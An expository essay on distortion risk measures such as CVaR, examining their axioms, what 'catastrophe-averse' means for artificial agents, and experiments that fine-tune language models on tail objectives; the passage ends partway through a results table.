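# Whether distortion risk measures suit catastrophe-averse artificial agents

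## How distortion risk measures work and what catastrophe aversion means

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number, so that a decision-maker can rank options. The average loss and the worst possible loss are two such measures. Distortion risk measures fall between them. Each is an average of the possible losses that gives the worst ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, trace the idea to the economist Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory of choice and to Wang's 1996 work on insurance premiums.

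The idea of using distortion risk measures in robotics came from finance. The best-known of these measures is conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines on market risk to use it. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) cites that change as a precedent and proposes that robots also judge their options with distortion risk measures. The measures have an obvious appeal for machines that could do serious damage. Whether they are suitable depends partly on what they compute and partly on which of several things people want when they ask for a catastrophe-averse agent.

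### The average of the worst cases

Give each outcome a loss, a number that is larger the worse the outcome is. A benefit is then a negative loss. Choose a fraction alpha, such as 5%. The value-at-risk (VaR) at alpha is the smallest loss level that the actual loss has at most an alpha chance of exceeding; statisticians call a cut-off of this kind a quantile. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at alpha is the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. Finance also calls it expected shortfall. With alpha at 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected loss, and as alpha shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst loss possible, so a smaller alpha means a more cautious agent. (Many finance papers count from the other end: the level that Bernard and colleagues would write as 0.95 is an alpha of 0.05.)

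Suppose a warehouse robot has a 90% chance of finishing its shift without damage, a 7% chance of damage costing 10 and a 3% chance of an accident costing 100. Take alpha to be 5%. The chance of losing more than 0 is 10%, which is too high, and the chance of losing more than 10 is 3%, which is low enough, so the VaR is 10. For the CVaR, collect the worst 5% of probability. It contains the whole 3% of the accident and 2 of the 7 percentage points of lesser damage:

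CVaR = (0.03 × 100 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.05 = 64

The expected loss, for comparison, is 3.7.

Splitting the middle outcome is the one fiddly step. CVaR is often described as the average loss given that the loss is at least the VaR, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these measures in planning and control, gives that reading as an intuition. It is right for smooth distributions, but for the warehouse robot it would give 37, because it includes all 7 percentage points of lesser damage. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, defines CVaR with a correction term for outcomes that straddle the cut-off. Without that term, the average can penalise diversification, which CVaR never does.

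### Distorting the probabilities

The same 64 comes out of a formula that covers the whole family. Picture a loss as a stack of layers: the first unit of loss, the second unit, and so on up. The expected loss is the sum over all layers of the probability that the loss goes that high. For a loss X that is never negative, this is the integral of P(X > z) over z from zero to infinity. A distortion risk measure puts a function g between the probability and the sum:

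ρ(X) = ∫ g(P(X > z)) dz, for z from 0 to infinity

The distortion g is a function that takes a probability and returns a number between 0 and 1. It never decreases, and it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Reinsurance contracts already divide catastrophe losses into layers, and Bernard and colleagues apply the formula to each layer. They apply a participant's distortion to the probability that the loss reaches a layer, which gives the participant's cost of holding that layer.

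CVaR has the distortion g(p) = min(p/alpha, 1), as in *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026). For the warehouse robot, alpha is 5%. The loss reaches the layers between 0 and 10 with probability 10%. Dividing by alpha gives 2, which the formula caps at 1, so these layers contribute 10. The loss reaches the layers between 10 and 100 with probability 3%, which becomes 0.6, so these layers contribute 90 × 0.6 = 54. The CVaR is the total, 64.

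For the general proof, let v be the VaR and assume it is non-negative. Below v, the probability of a larger loss is above alpha, so g equals 1 and the layers contribute v. From v upward, g divides each probability by alpha, so the layers contribute the average overshoot beyond v divided by alpha, or E[max(X − v, 0)]/alpha. Multiplying the sum of these two parts by alpha gives the total loss in the worst fraction alpha, which consists of v times alpha plus any losses beyond v. When losses can be negative, the formula also includes the integral of g(P(X > z)) − 1 over negative z, which counts benefits against losses.

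Seen outcome by outcome, the distortion has reassigned the weights.

| Loss | Probability | Weight in CVaR at alpha = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The 90% of shifts in which nothing goes wrong get no weight. A gentler distortion, such as g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², gives them some weight. The measure is then the expected value of the worse of two independent draws, which is about 7.2 for the robot's shift.

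In the widest sense, VaR is a distortion risk measure, with a distortion that jumps from 0 to 1 at alpha (*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, 2026). A distortion is concave when its slope never rises as p grows, so that the rarest and worst layers get the most weight relative to their probability. VaR's distortion is not concave because it is flat at zero before it jumps. The concave measures are the pessimistic ones, and Majumdar and Pavone reserve the name "distortion risk metric" for them, which suits a discussion of cautious agents. Concave measures are also called spectral risk measures, because each can be written as a weighted average of quantiles, with weights that never fall as outcomes get worse.

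### Six properties and one family

Four properties define what the literature calls a coherent risk measure:

- Monotonicity: an option that loses at least as much as another in every outcome has at least as high a risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c to every outcome raises the risk by c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
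- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses taken together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Two further properties narrow the field:

- Comonotonic additivity: when two losses rise and fall together, the risk of the pair is exactly the sum of the separate risks.
- Law invariance: two losses with the same probability distribution have the same risk.

Majumdar and Pavone hold that any sensible robot should respect all six, on the assumption that its costs are amounts of money.

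VaR has five of these properties but lacks subadditivity. Tasche gives an example with two independent losses, each with a VaR of 98 at an alpha of 1%. Their combined VaR is about 203, which is more than the sum of 196, so pooling them appears to add risk. The entropic risk measure, which is popular in control theory and corresponds to expected utility with an exponential utility function, lacks positive homogeneity. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) gives it as an example of a measure outside the distortion class.

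A risk measure has all six properties exactly when it is a mixture of CVaRs, meaning a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of alpha, with non-negative weights that add up to one. (The weights can also be spread continuously over alpha.) This is because any concave distortion is a weighted average of the kinked lines min(p/alpha, 1), and under the integral formula, averaging distortions averages the corresponding risk measures. For example, the worse-of-two-draws measure is the mixture that weights each alpha between 0 and 1 in proportion to alpha. Expected loss puts all its weight on alpha = 1, and the worst case puts all its weight on the limit as alpha approaches zero.

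Tasche's proof of this result assumes a set of outcomes rich enough to contain a uniformly random number, and the result can fail without that assumption. In a world with just two outcomes, of probability 0.3 and 0.7, no two different losses share a distribution, so every risk measure is law-invariant. An agent that averages losses with the wrong probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, then satisfies all six properties without using a mixture of CVaRs. The result holds again if the agent can draw random numbers.

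Majumdar and Pavone, and Akella and colleagues, describe coherent measures in a second way. Each measure equals the highest expected loss an adversary could cause by choosing from some fixed set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/alpha. In the warehouse example, alpha was 5%, so the limit was a factor of 20, and the accident's probability rose by that factor, from 3% to 60%.

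### Yaari's dual theory

*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) derives the same formula from axioms about preferences between gambles. The standard theory, expected utility, relies on an independence axiom, which says that an agent that prefers gamble A to gamble B must also prefer a coin toss between A and a third gamble C to a coin toss between B and C. Yaari's axiom mixes payments instead of probabilities. If the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer half of A's payment plus half of C's to half of B's plus half of C's. This axiom pairs payments by rank, the worst result of one gamble with the worst of the other, and so on up to the best.

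EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a university handbook page, lists the other requirements: the agent's ranking must be complete and consistent, depend only on the gambles' distributions, not change abruptly when the gambles change slightly, and respect clear improvements. An agent meets all of these and the new independence axiom if and only if it ranks gambles by an integral of distorted probabilities. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) shows that Yaari's axiom, restated for risk measures, can replace comonotonic additivity. Concave distortion risk measures therefore represent the preferences of a pessimistic agent in Yaari's theory.

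Such an agent differs from an expected-utility maximiser in the source of its caution. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) explains, in terms of costs, that expected utility magnifies the effects of bad outcomes, while Yaari's agent overstates their probability. Yaari's agent values outcomes linearly, so at given odds the second million of loss counts as much as the first. Rank-dependent utility generalises both theories by combining distorted probabilities with a curved utility function. It reduces to expected utility without the distortion, and to Yaari's theory without the curve.

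Yaari wanted to separate dislike of risk from the declining value of extra wealth for its own sake. He called them "horses of different colors" and complained that expected utility tied them together. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that it does not. They split the standard utility function into one part for the value of money under certainty and another for the attitude to pure risk, so two people who value money identically can still differ in how much risk they will take. If they are right, a designer could set an agent's two attitudes independently without abandoning expected utility.

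### A test gamble

An agent's choice between acting and doing nothing illustrates much of how these measures behave. Doing nothing has a loss of zero. Acting causes harm L with probability p and otherwise brings a benefit b, so its loss is L with probability p and −b with probability 1 − p. The agent acts when the measured risk of acting is at most zero, the risk of doing nothing.

Consider an agent that uses CVaR. If alpha is no larger than p, the worst fraction alpha of outcomes consists entirely of harm, the CVaR is L, and the agent refuses. If alpha is larger than p, the worst fraction takes in all of the harm and, to fill the remaining alpha − p, some of the benefit:

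CVaR = (pL − (alpha − p)b) / alpha

This is zero or less when (alpha − p)b is at least pL. Rearranging, the agent accepts exactly when

alpha ≥ p(1 + L/b)

The right-hand side is always greater than p, so the condition also covers the case of small alpha. For a general distortion g, the same steps give g(p) ≤ b/(L + b).

Suppose a controller in a chemical plant can raise output for a gain of 100, but with a 1% chance of an accident that results in a net loss of 900 instead. The threshold for alpha is 0.01 × (1 + 9) = 0.10, and the controller raises output only if its alpha is higher. A risk-neutral controller (alpha = 1) raises output because the average gain is 90. A controller with an alpha of 20% also raises it, because the CVaR of the loss is −50. At an alpha of 5%, the CVaR is +100, so the controller leaves the settings alone.

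The condition depends on the harm and the benefit only through their ratio. It also implies that when alpha exceeds p, the agent will accept a gamble with any harm, however large, if the benefit is large enough. When p(1 + L/b) is greater than 1, the gamble has a negative expected value, and a CVaR agent rejects it at every alpha.

### Four things "catastrophe-averse" can mean

In one sense, an agent is catastrophe-averse if it would rather face a 1% chance of losing 100 than a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, even though the expected losses are equal. A curved utility function can produce this preference, and so can a distortion function that stays curved all the way down to probability zero. The worse-of-two-draws measure scores the first risk at 1.990 and the second at 1.999, a slight preference for the first. CVaR at 5% gives both a score of 20. It scores two risks with equal expected losses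 differently only when the more probable one has a probability above alpha, which is 5% here. For example, a 10% chance of losing 10 scores 10, while a 1% chance of losing 100 scores 20.

Catastrophe aversion can also mean caution that grows with the stakes. If we multiply L and b in the test gamble by a thousand and leave p unchanged, an agent that is catastrophe-averse in this second sense might accept the original gamble but reject the enlarged one. The strongest version is sensitivity to large losses, which requires that any gamble with some chance of a loss become unacceptable when scaled up far enough. This second sense compares a small gamble with a larger copy at the same odds, whereas the first concerns the trade-off between size and probability.

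Engineers often understand catastrophe aversion differently. They set a disaster threshold D and require the probability of a loss above D to stay below some small number. This rule, known in control theory as a chance constraint, amounts to a ceiling on VaR. Majumdar and Pavone find it well suited to yes-or-no events such as collisions but poorly suited to losses that vary in size, because it doesn't depend on how far a loss exceeds D. Under a chance constraint alone, a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing twice D is as acceptable as the same risk of losing a million times D. A ceiling on CVaR is stricter. CVaR is never below VaR at the same alpha, so keeping CVaR at or below D also keeps the probability of a loss above D at or below alpha.

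Finally, catastrophe aversion can mean giving rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability. A concave distortion does this by construction, and CVaR at 5% multiplies the weight of the worst outcomes by up to 20. But the multiplier depends on an outcome's rank among the possible outcomes, not on its absolute size. If the worst thing that can happen to the warehouse robot is a scratch, with a probability of 1%, the scratch gets the full factor of 20, just as a fatal accident would in its place.

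An agent can have some of these traits without the others. One that maximises expected utility with an exponential utility function can have the first and second traits but lacks the fourth, because it does not distort probabilities. A CVaR agent has the fourth but lacks the second, because its acceptance condition depends only on the ratio L/b. A designer who is worried about the second trait but asks for "tail sensitivity" may therefore get an agent with the fourth, which does not address the worry.

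### How bad is a catastrophe?

All four meanings concern attitudes, and none specifies how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) supply a scale for that in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They object to the usual practice of judging performance against the best or worst achievable. An agent that falls short of the best achievable performance may still leave everyone better off. The worst achievable performance is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the common worry about AI is an agent that causes serious harm as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

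Their scale has two fixed points, and it runs in values, where higher is better. Baseline value is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a future that is statistically independent of what people want and that follows the simplest possible probability distribution, in the sense of the shortest computer program. Performance V is then eta-catastrophic, for eta between 0 and 1, if

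V ≤ eta × (orthogonal value) + (1 − eta) × (baseline value)

A robot that knocks over a vase performs just below baseline value, so its eta is close to zero. An eta of 1 means a drop to orthogonal value, which the three researchers interpret as undoing the benefits of past and continuing human activity. They give the example of a player who has spent a long time constructing a city in the building game Minecraft. If the same world were filled with random blocks, the city would be gone, along with nearly anything else the player might value. Yet the random world is better than one full of structures the player loathes, which is why orthogonal value lies well above the worst case. In a toy grid world that the researchers can solve exactly, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less would be half-catastrophic. The scale makes sense only where baseline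 value is higher than orthogonal value, as they expect it to be in realistic settings.

Baseline value, the result of leaving things alone, corresponds to zero in the test gamble, and the distance down to orthogonal value gives a natural size for a total catastrophe L. However, the definition is not risk-averse, because performance is an expected value over the designer's uncertainty. If baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, an agent that takes a 1% chance of dropping to 0 and otherwise stays at 100 has a performance of 99, the same as an agent certain to do 1 unit of damage. If the gamble also adds a benefit of 2 in the other 99% of cases, performance rises to 100.98. This is above baseline and so not catastrophic to any degree under the definition, although the chance of losing everything is still 1%. A CVaR agent would accept that gamble only if its alpha were at least 0.51.

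## The argument for giving agents these objectives

A plan can have a good expected value and still carry a small chance of losing everything. Majumdar and Pavone raise this objection first in their 2017 paper, which roboticists still cite in 2026. Robot planners usually give each outcome a cost and minimise the average. The paper asks whether a passenger would happily ride in a self-driving car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash. Majumdar and Pavone accept the average where costs have no long tail, but a self-driving car's costs have one.

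Planning for the worst case, by contrast, is too cautious. It suits low-level jobs such as tracking a fixed path, but a car whose only goal is never to crash would stay parked.

A designer could also keep average cost as the objective and change the costs themselves, for instance by counting a crash as ten times its repair bill. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this soon turns into "cost function hacking", by which they seem to mean adjusting penalties by hand until the behaviour looks right. They say a careless choice can make the robot act irrationally. They add that people don't maximise expected utility. In experiments people avoid gambles with unknown odds, and some theories that fit this behaviour resemble distortion risk measures. This evidence is weak support for a design rule, since a robot doesn't have to choose the way people do.

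### An imaginary regulator

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government agency, the Robot Certification Agency, to help choose among the rules that lie between the average and the worst case. Before an owner may deploy a robot, the agency requires a deposit large enough to satisfy it that the owner can cover the robot's possible costs, such as fuel, time, wear and crashes. The robot's risk is defined as the size of this deposit. A risk-neutral agency asks for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one asks for the worst possible cost. The agency is only a teaching device, and in practice the robot would compute the figure itself and use it to choose between its options.

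The story needs costs in money, and the paper makes this an explicit axiom, ahead of the other six. Control engineers often work with more abstract penalties, such as the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort of getting there. Majumdar and Pavone prefer money because a deposit then means something, and because it might help with insuring robots. They read the six properties as follows:

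- Monotonicity: if one car costs no more than another in sunshine and no more in rain, the agency can't demand a bigger deposit for it.
- Translation invariance: if the owner also owes a certain fee, the deposit rises by exactly that fee.
- Positive homogeneity: if every cost doubles, so does the deposit. They compare this to a change of currency, a comparison that needs a closer look when the question is how to value large losses.
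- Subadditivity: two robots together need at most the sum of their separate deposits, because one may make up for the other's failure.
- Comonotone additivity: if two robots always do badly together, pooling them saves nothing and the deposits simply add up.
- Law invariance: a robot that costs 1 on heads and 10 on tails needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 on heads and 1 on tails.

Advocates of distortion risk measures also want a robot's risk assessments at different times to agree when it makes a series of decisions, and they propose applying the measure again at every step.

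### Two rules that go wrong

Majumdar and Pavone then show what can happen to a robot whose rule breaks the axioms. The first rule is mean-variance, popular in robotics, which adds a multiple of the variance to the expected cost. Four disturbances are equally likely. Controller A costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and controller B costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. B is never better than A and is worse in the first case. With a multiplier of 1, the scores are:

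A: 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75

B: 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375

The robot picks B. A's better first outcome lowers its average loss by 0.25 but raises its variance by 0.5625, so the rule penalizes A for doing better in that outcome. The robot makes the same choice with any variance multiplier above 4/9.

The second rule is value-at-risk. Option A costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Option B costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At an alpha of 30%, the VaR of A is 2 and the VaR of B is 1.99, so the robot chooses a one-in-five chance of losing 10 billion to save a hundredth of a unit. CVaR at the same alpha gives about 2.67 for A and 6.7 billion for B. (VaR would also get the answer right at any alpha below 20%. The trouble is that a designer has to know in advance how likely the disaster is.)

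Both examples fairly criticize their targets. But plain expected cost also gets both right, with 2.5 against 2.75 in the first and 1.8 against roughly 2 billion in the second. So does exponential utility, or any other rule that averages a rising, upward-curving function of cost. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer a distorted probability to a curved cost scale. Within the paper, only the axioms and the remark about hacking might provide one.

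The table follows Majumdar and Pavone's comparison, with one correction. They say that mean-variance satisfies only law invariance, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that cost and leaves the variance unchanged. The standard semi-deviation measure is the mean plus a penalty for costs above the mean.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Comonotone additive | Law-invariant |
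|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, CVaR, worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Standard semi-deviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropic risk measure | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The top row is a little awkward for the argument because expected cost and the worst case, the two rules Majumdar and Pavone set out to improve on, pass every test. The axioms determine the measure's form but not how cautious it should be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest observing how people handle risk in a given application and fitting a measure to their choices. Otherwise, a designer has to pick a distortion by hand, which is open to much the same objection as picking a cost function by hand.

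Wang and Chapman (2021), in their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, point out that CVaR's one setting is easier to interpret than exponential utility's. CVaR's setting, alpha, is the fraction of worst cases it considers. The setting in exponential utility is roughly a weight on the variance, but only when the setting and the variance are small enough. However, they found CVaR much harder to optimise over a sequence of decisions, because the best action can depend on the whole history so far. For a simulated stormwater system, their code took 10 minutes with exponential utility and 136 hours with CVaR on 30 processor cores, though they had not written it for speed. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026), which lists robotics among its applications, gives a faster way to calculate CVaR for a known distribution, but it doesn't remove the need to search over histories.

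### How far the deposit carries the axioms

Monotonicity asks little of the deposit story and nothing of money. It needs only an agreed order from better to worse.

Law invariance also works in any unit, but the story supports it only if the agency assesses each robot separately. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, and every other robot in the city breaks down in the rain. One robot costs 10 in rain and 1 in sunshine, and a second costs 1 in rain and 10 in sunshine. An agency worried about citywide disasters would want a bigger deposit from the first, because its larger cost comes when the other robots are also failing. Law invariance requires the agency to treat the two alike, unless it applies the measure to the whole city's combined costs.

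Translation invariance assumes that losses can be offset with money, or something very like it. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give the financial interpretation, in which the measured risk is the smallest cut in costs that would make the position acceptable. This is sensible for repair bills but harder to accept for harms that no payment can undo. Majumdar and Pavone describe the deposit as the amount that makes a task risk-free. That is roughly true for an owner whose car is dented, but not for anyone the car kills. An owner also cannot post a deposit against damage larger than everything they own. The financial interpretation is therefore weakest for the losses that a catastrophe-averse agent is supposed to avoid.

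An agency could easily take "satisfied that the owner can cover the costs" to mean "covered 99% of the time", in which case it is using VaR. Because VaR is not subadditive, the agency could demand more for two robots together than for the same two apart, and an owner could save money by registering them under two companies. That loophole is a good reason to want subadditivity, but the reason doesn't come from the deposit itself. In finance, the principle is that a merger creates no extra risk. Wang and Chapman extend it to any system of parts that don't work against one another. If two robots each leak a chemical that is harmless alone but explosive in combination, the joint cost is not the sum of two separate costs, and the axiom doesn't apply.

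Comonotone additivity is the most demanding axiom in the argument. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2022) quotes the traditional view that pooling comonotone risks brings "no benefit (and no downside either)". The deposit story supports the claim that there is no benefit, but not the claim that there is no downside. If two identical robots always fail together, at a cost of 100 each, and their owner can survive a loss of 100 but not one of 200, the agency has a reason to ask for more than twice the deposit for one robot. The axiom forbids it from doing so.

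Comonotone additivity also implies positive homogeneity, which means that scaling a cost scales its risk by the same factor. Any cost rises and falls with itself, so the axiom makes the risk of twice a cost equal to twice its risk, and Iancu and colleagues note that the implication holds in general. A designer who wants risk to grow faster than the stakes therefore has to give up both properties, as exponential utility does. In Wang and Chapman's example, a cost that is 1 with probability 20% and 2 otherwise has a risk of about 1.865 under exponential utility. Doubling the cost raises the risk to 3.81, where homogeneity would require 3.73. Wang and Chapman count this as a failure of coherence, but an agency that fears large losses might well want it.

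### Whose losses the deposit covers

Santos and colleagues also review an objection from banking. If a deposit exists to protect other people, it should depend only on the losses, because an institution with limited liability keeps its profits in good times and can walk away from its debts in bad ones. Distortion risk measures generally don't work like this. Suppose a delivery robot has a 2% chance of doing 100 of damage to bystanders, and otherwise earns its owner b. At an alpha of 5%, its CVaR is

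(0.02 × 100 − 0.03 × b) / 0.05 = 40 − 0.6b

The deposit a robot needs falls as it earns more, even though bystanders face the same danger. A robot that earns nothing needs a deposit of 40, one that earns 50 needs 10, and one that earns 67 needs none.

The only measure that satisfies comonotone additivity and ignores gains completely is the trivial one that scores everything zero. Santos and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, that gains make no difference whenever the measured risk is zero or more. Among law-invariant measures with translation invariance and comonotone additivity, only VaR meets this requirement. If the measure must also reward diversification, only the maximum loss remains. An agency that wanted to protect the public and insisted on all six axioms would therefore have to judge the car by its maximum loss, and would keep it off the road.

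This problem doesn't arise when the calculation includes no gains, as in Majumdar and Pavone's examples of costs. But an agent that has to decide between acting and doing nothing must count the benefits of acting somewhere. A designer can leave them out of the risk measure by using it only to cap harm. The measure is then a constraint on the agent, and its objective is something else. Another option is a shortfall risk measure, which is the smallest deposit that keeps the average of some increasing function of the uncovered loss below a limit. Santos and colleagues show that these measures pass the weaker test, and the function can be curved to give very large losses more weight.

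A real agency would also face a practical problem in checking companies' risk estimates against what later happened. Checking them is easiest if some scoring rule rewards the most accurate forecast. Santos and colleagues report that, among law-invariant measures with comonotone additivity, only expected loss and VaR have such a rule, so CVaR on its own does not.

Majumdar and Pavone also have doubts, but about different cases. They consider a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, with a penalty for each. It can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the separate risks would mean or what diversifying between them would involve. They ask whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity should be dropped or replaced for this kind of low-level control, but hold that the other four properties should apply to any robot. Those four do not exclude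 VaR, the rule that did not account for the 10 billion.

### What later researchers kept

Roboticists have mostly kept the axioms without their monetary interpretation. *Robust Motion Planning in the Presence of Estimation Uncertainty* (2021) and *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) both list all six properties as desirable and repeat the criticisms of mean-variance and VaR. The two passages are almost identically worded, so they hardly count as independent endorsements.

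Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the same class of measures into the training of learning agents. They apply it to the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Their proofs show another attraction of the axioms, which is that they make the algebra work. A learning agent typically values its position as today's cost c plus a discount factor γ times the future cost X. Translation invariance and homogeneity together give

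ρ(c + γX) = c + γρ(X)

so the agent can update its estimates one step at a time, much as it would with ordinary averages. That is a good reason for an engineer to like homogeneity. It has no bearing on whether an agent should be indifferent to the size of the stakes.

Many others require only the four coherence properties. Akella and colleagues do so in their survey, crediting Majumdar and Pavone, as do *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) and *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025). *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) also considers only coherent measures, and uses CVaR because CVaR distinguishes between tail events. In industry, Naver Labs has trained a wheeled-robot navigation policy that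 takes the desired level of caution as an input, and cites the ability to optimise coherent measures as an advantage of its method.

VaR is still used despite criticism. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses it alongside CVaR, and Akella and colleagues accept that it suits some tasks. Law invariance has the widest support, as the only property that every measure in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) satisfies.

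The costs in this later work are usually physical quantities or task scores. Akella and colleagues give distance from an obstacle, distance from a goal and energy used as examples. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, adopt all six axioms for simulated vehicles avoiding obstacles, citing Majumdar and Pavone's claim that the axioms lead to rational risk assessment. Their loss is the distance between an obstacle's predicted and actual position, minus a safety margin. The change-of-units argument still applies, since metres convert to feet, but the deposit argument doesn't, because a distance can't be held as a deposit and it is hard to say what one robot's distance plus another's would measure. Losing the original rationale does little harm here, because Eom and Ersal use the measure to limit a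 single quantity while a separate objective guides the vehicle. It would matter more for an agent whose whole objective was a distortion risk measure. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes a related criticism that many methods optimise an abstract risk defined on task rewards without specifying how to build it from the warning signs a vehicle receives.

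Wang and Chapman defend coherence but reject the idea that one measure is right for every machine. They think penalising the variance of a car's distance from its planned path may be appropriate in ordinary driving, even though mean-variance is not coherent. In a collision, the passengers' maximum acceleration may matter more. For flood defences, they prefer the CVaR of the highest water level, because variance would also penalise unusually low water.

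*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) departs most clearly from the six axioms. Its framework for self-driving cars requires only monotonicity. Each rule of the road has its own way of quantifying violations, such as the kinetic energy transferred in a collision, and its own risk measure and threshold. The car scores a planned route on each rule by how far the risk exceeds the threshold, and all routes below the threshold count as equally good on that rule. A ranking then determines which rules take priority. Wongpiromsarn doesn't argue that the other five axioms are wrong, and a designer may still choose CVaR for any rule. But the framework never adds violations of different rules together, so it doesn't need a common unit for them. It even lets some rules go unranked against each other, and Wongpiromsarn's example is the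 safety of property and the safety of animals.

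## What agents trained on tail objectives have done

The case for tail objectives has so far rested on axioms and hypothetical robots, but researchers have also trained agents on these objectives and compared them with agents trained on the average outcome. Most recent experiments use language models, and the disaster is usually an offensive or harmful answer.

### Early methods

An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates only the average return of each action, but a distortion risk measure needs the whole spread of returns, which a distributional learner estimates. Will Dabney and three colleagues introduced a well-known distributional method, implicit quantile networks, in 2018. Their network takes a situation and a number between 0 and 1, and outputs that quantile of each action's return. Averaging only the worst quantiles gives an action's CVaR.

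Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A scoring model, trained on people's preferences, grades the language model's answers, and training makes well-graded answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model helps keep the text readable. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) changes only which answers the model learns from. Its method, RA-RLHF, grades a full batch of answers but eventually trains only on the lowest-graded fraction, alpha. It narrows the batch gradually because a model that sees only bad answers may never learn what a good one looks like.

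They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to finish film reviews on a positive note and to continue online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the average loss (the sentiment score with its sign reversed) was 1.16 after ordinary RLHF and 0.44 after RA-RLHF. This gap is large but imprecise, because each method had only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on two toxicity tasks were smaller and steadier, with the loss falling from −1.69 to −2.06 on one and from −2.56 to −2.83 on the other. RA-RLHF also did better in a single run with the larger GPT-J.

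Chaudhary and colleagues report that scores improved across all prompts, not just the worst, but the text became slightly less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary writing, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the review task. These tail figures are averages over the hardest prompts, not over the worst answers. An answer can also score well without being good. Given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the RA-RLHF model added that the acting was fantastic.

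### From a tail to a training signal

Discarding most of a batch is a crude way to get at the tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a formula that keeps every answer. For a loss X, CVaR at alpha is the smallest value that the following expression can take as the threshold t varies:

t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / alpha

The VaR is a threshold that achieves this minimum. Written for losses, the training procedure is:

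1. Draw a prompt and a value of alpha, and have the model write several answers.
2. Give each answer a loss, which is its reward with the sign reversed plus the penalty for drifting.
3. Have a second, smaller network guess the threshold t for that prompt and that alpha.
4. Replace each loss X with t + max(X − t, 0)/alpha. Answers below the threshold all get the same value, and above it each extra unit of loss counts 1/alpha times.
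5. Adjust the language model so that answers with high replaced losses become less likely.
6. Raise the threshold if more than a fraction alpha of the answers exceed it, and lower it if fewer do.

The warehouse robot from the first section shows why this works. Its alpha was 5% and its VaR was 10. Shifts with no damage or minor damage get a value of 10, while a shift with an accident, a loss of 100, gets 10 + 90/0.05 = 1,810. The average of these values is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 1,810 = 64, which is the CVaR. Standard training methods can reduce that average like any other. But only the 3% of shifts with an accident get a value other than 10, so the robot learns nothing about which actions are safer from a batch without one.

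Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments five times each on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The model takes alpha as an input, so a user can change its caution without retraining it. On a task about harmful answers, this adjustable model came within 0.04 points of models trained separately for each level of caution. An untrained model did badly when told how cautious to be.

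The separately trained models, which use RA-RLHF, show more clearly what is lost by training on a tail objective. The table compares training on the worst 10% with training on the worst 90%, which is close to training on the average. All figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Loss | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score, worst 20% of answers | −8.48 | −5.57 |
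| Harm score, worst 80% | −9.14 | −8.74 |
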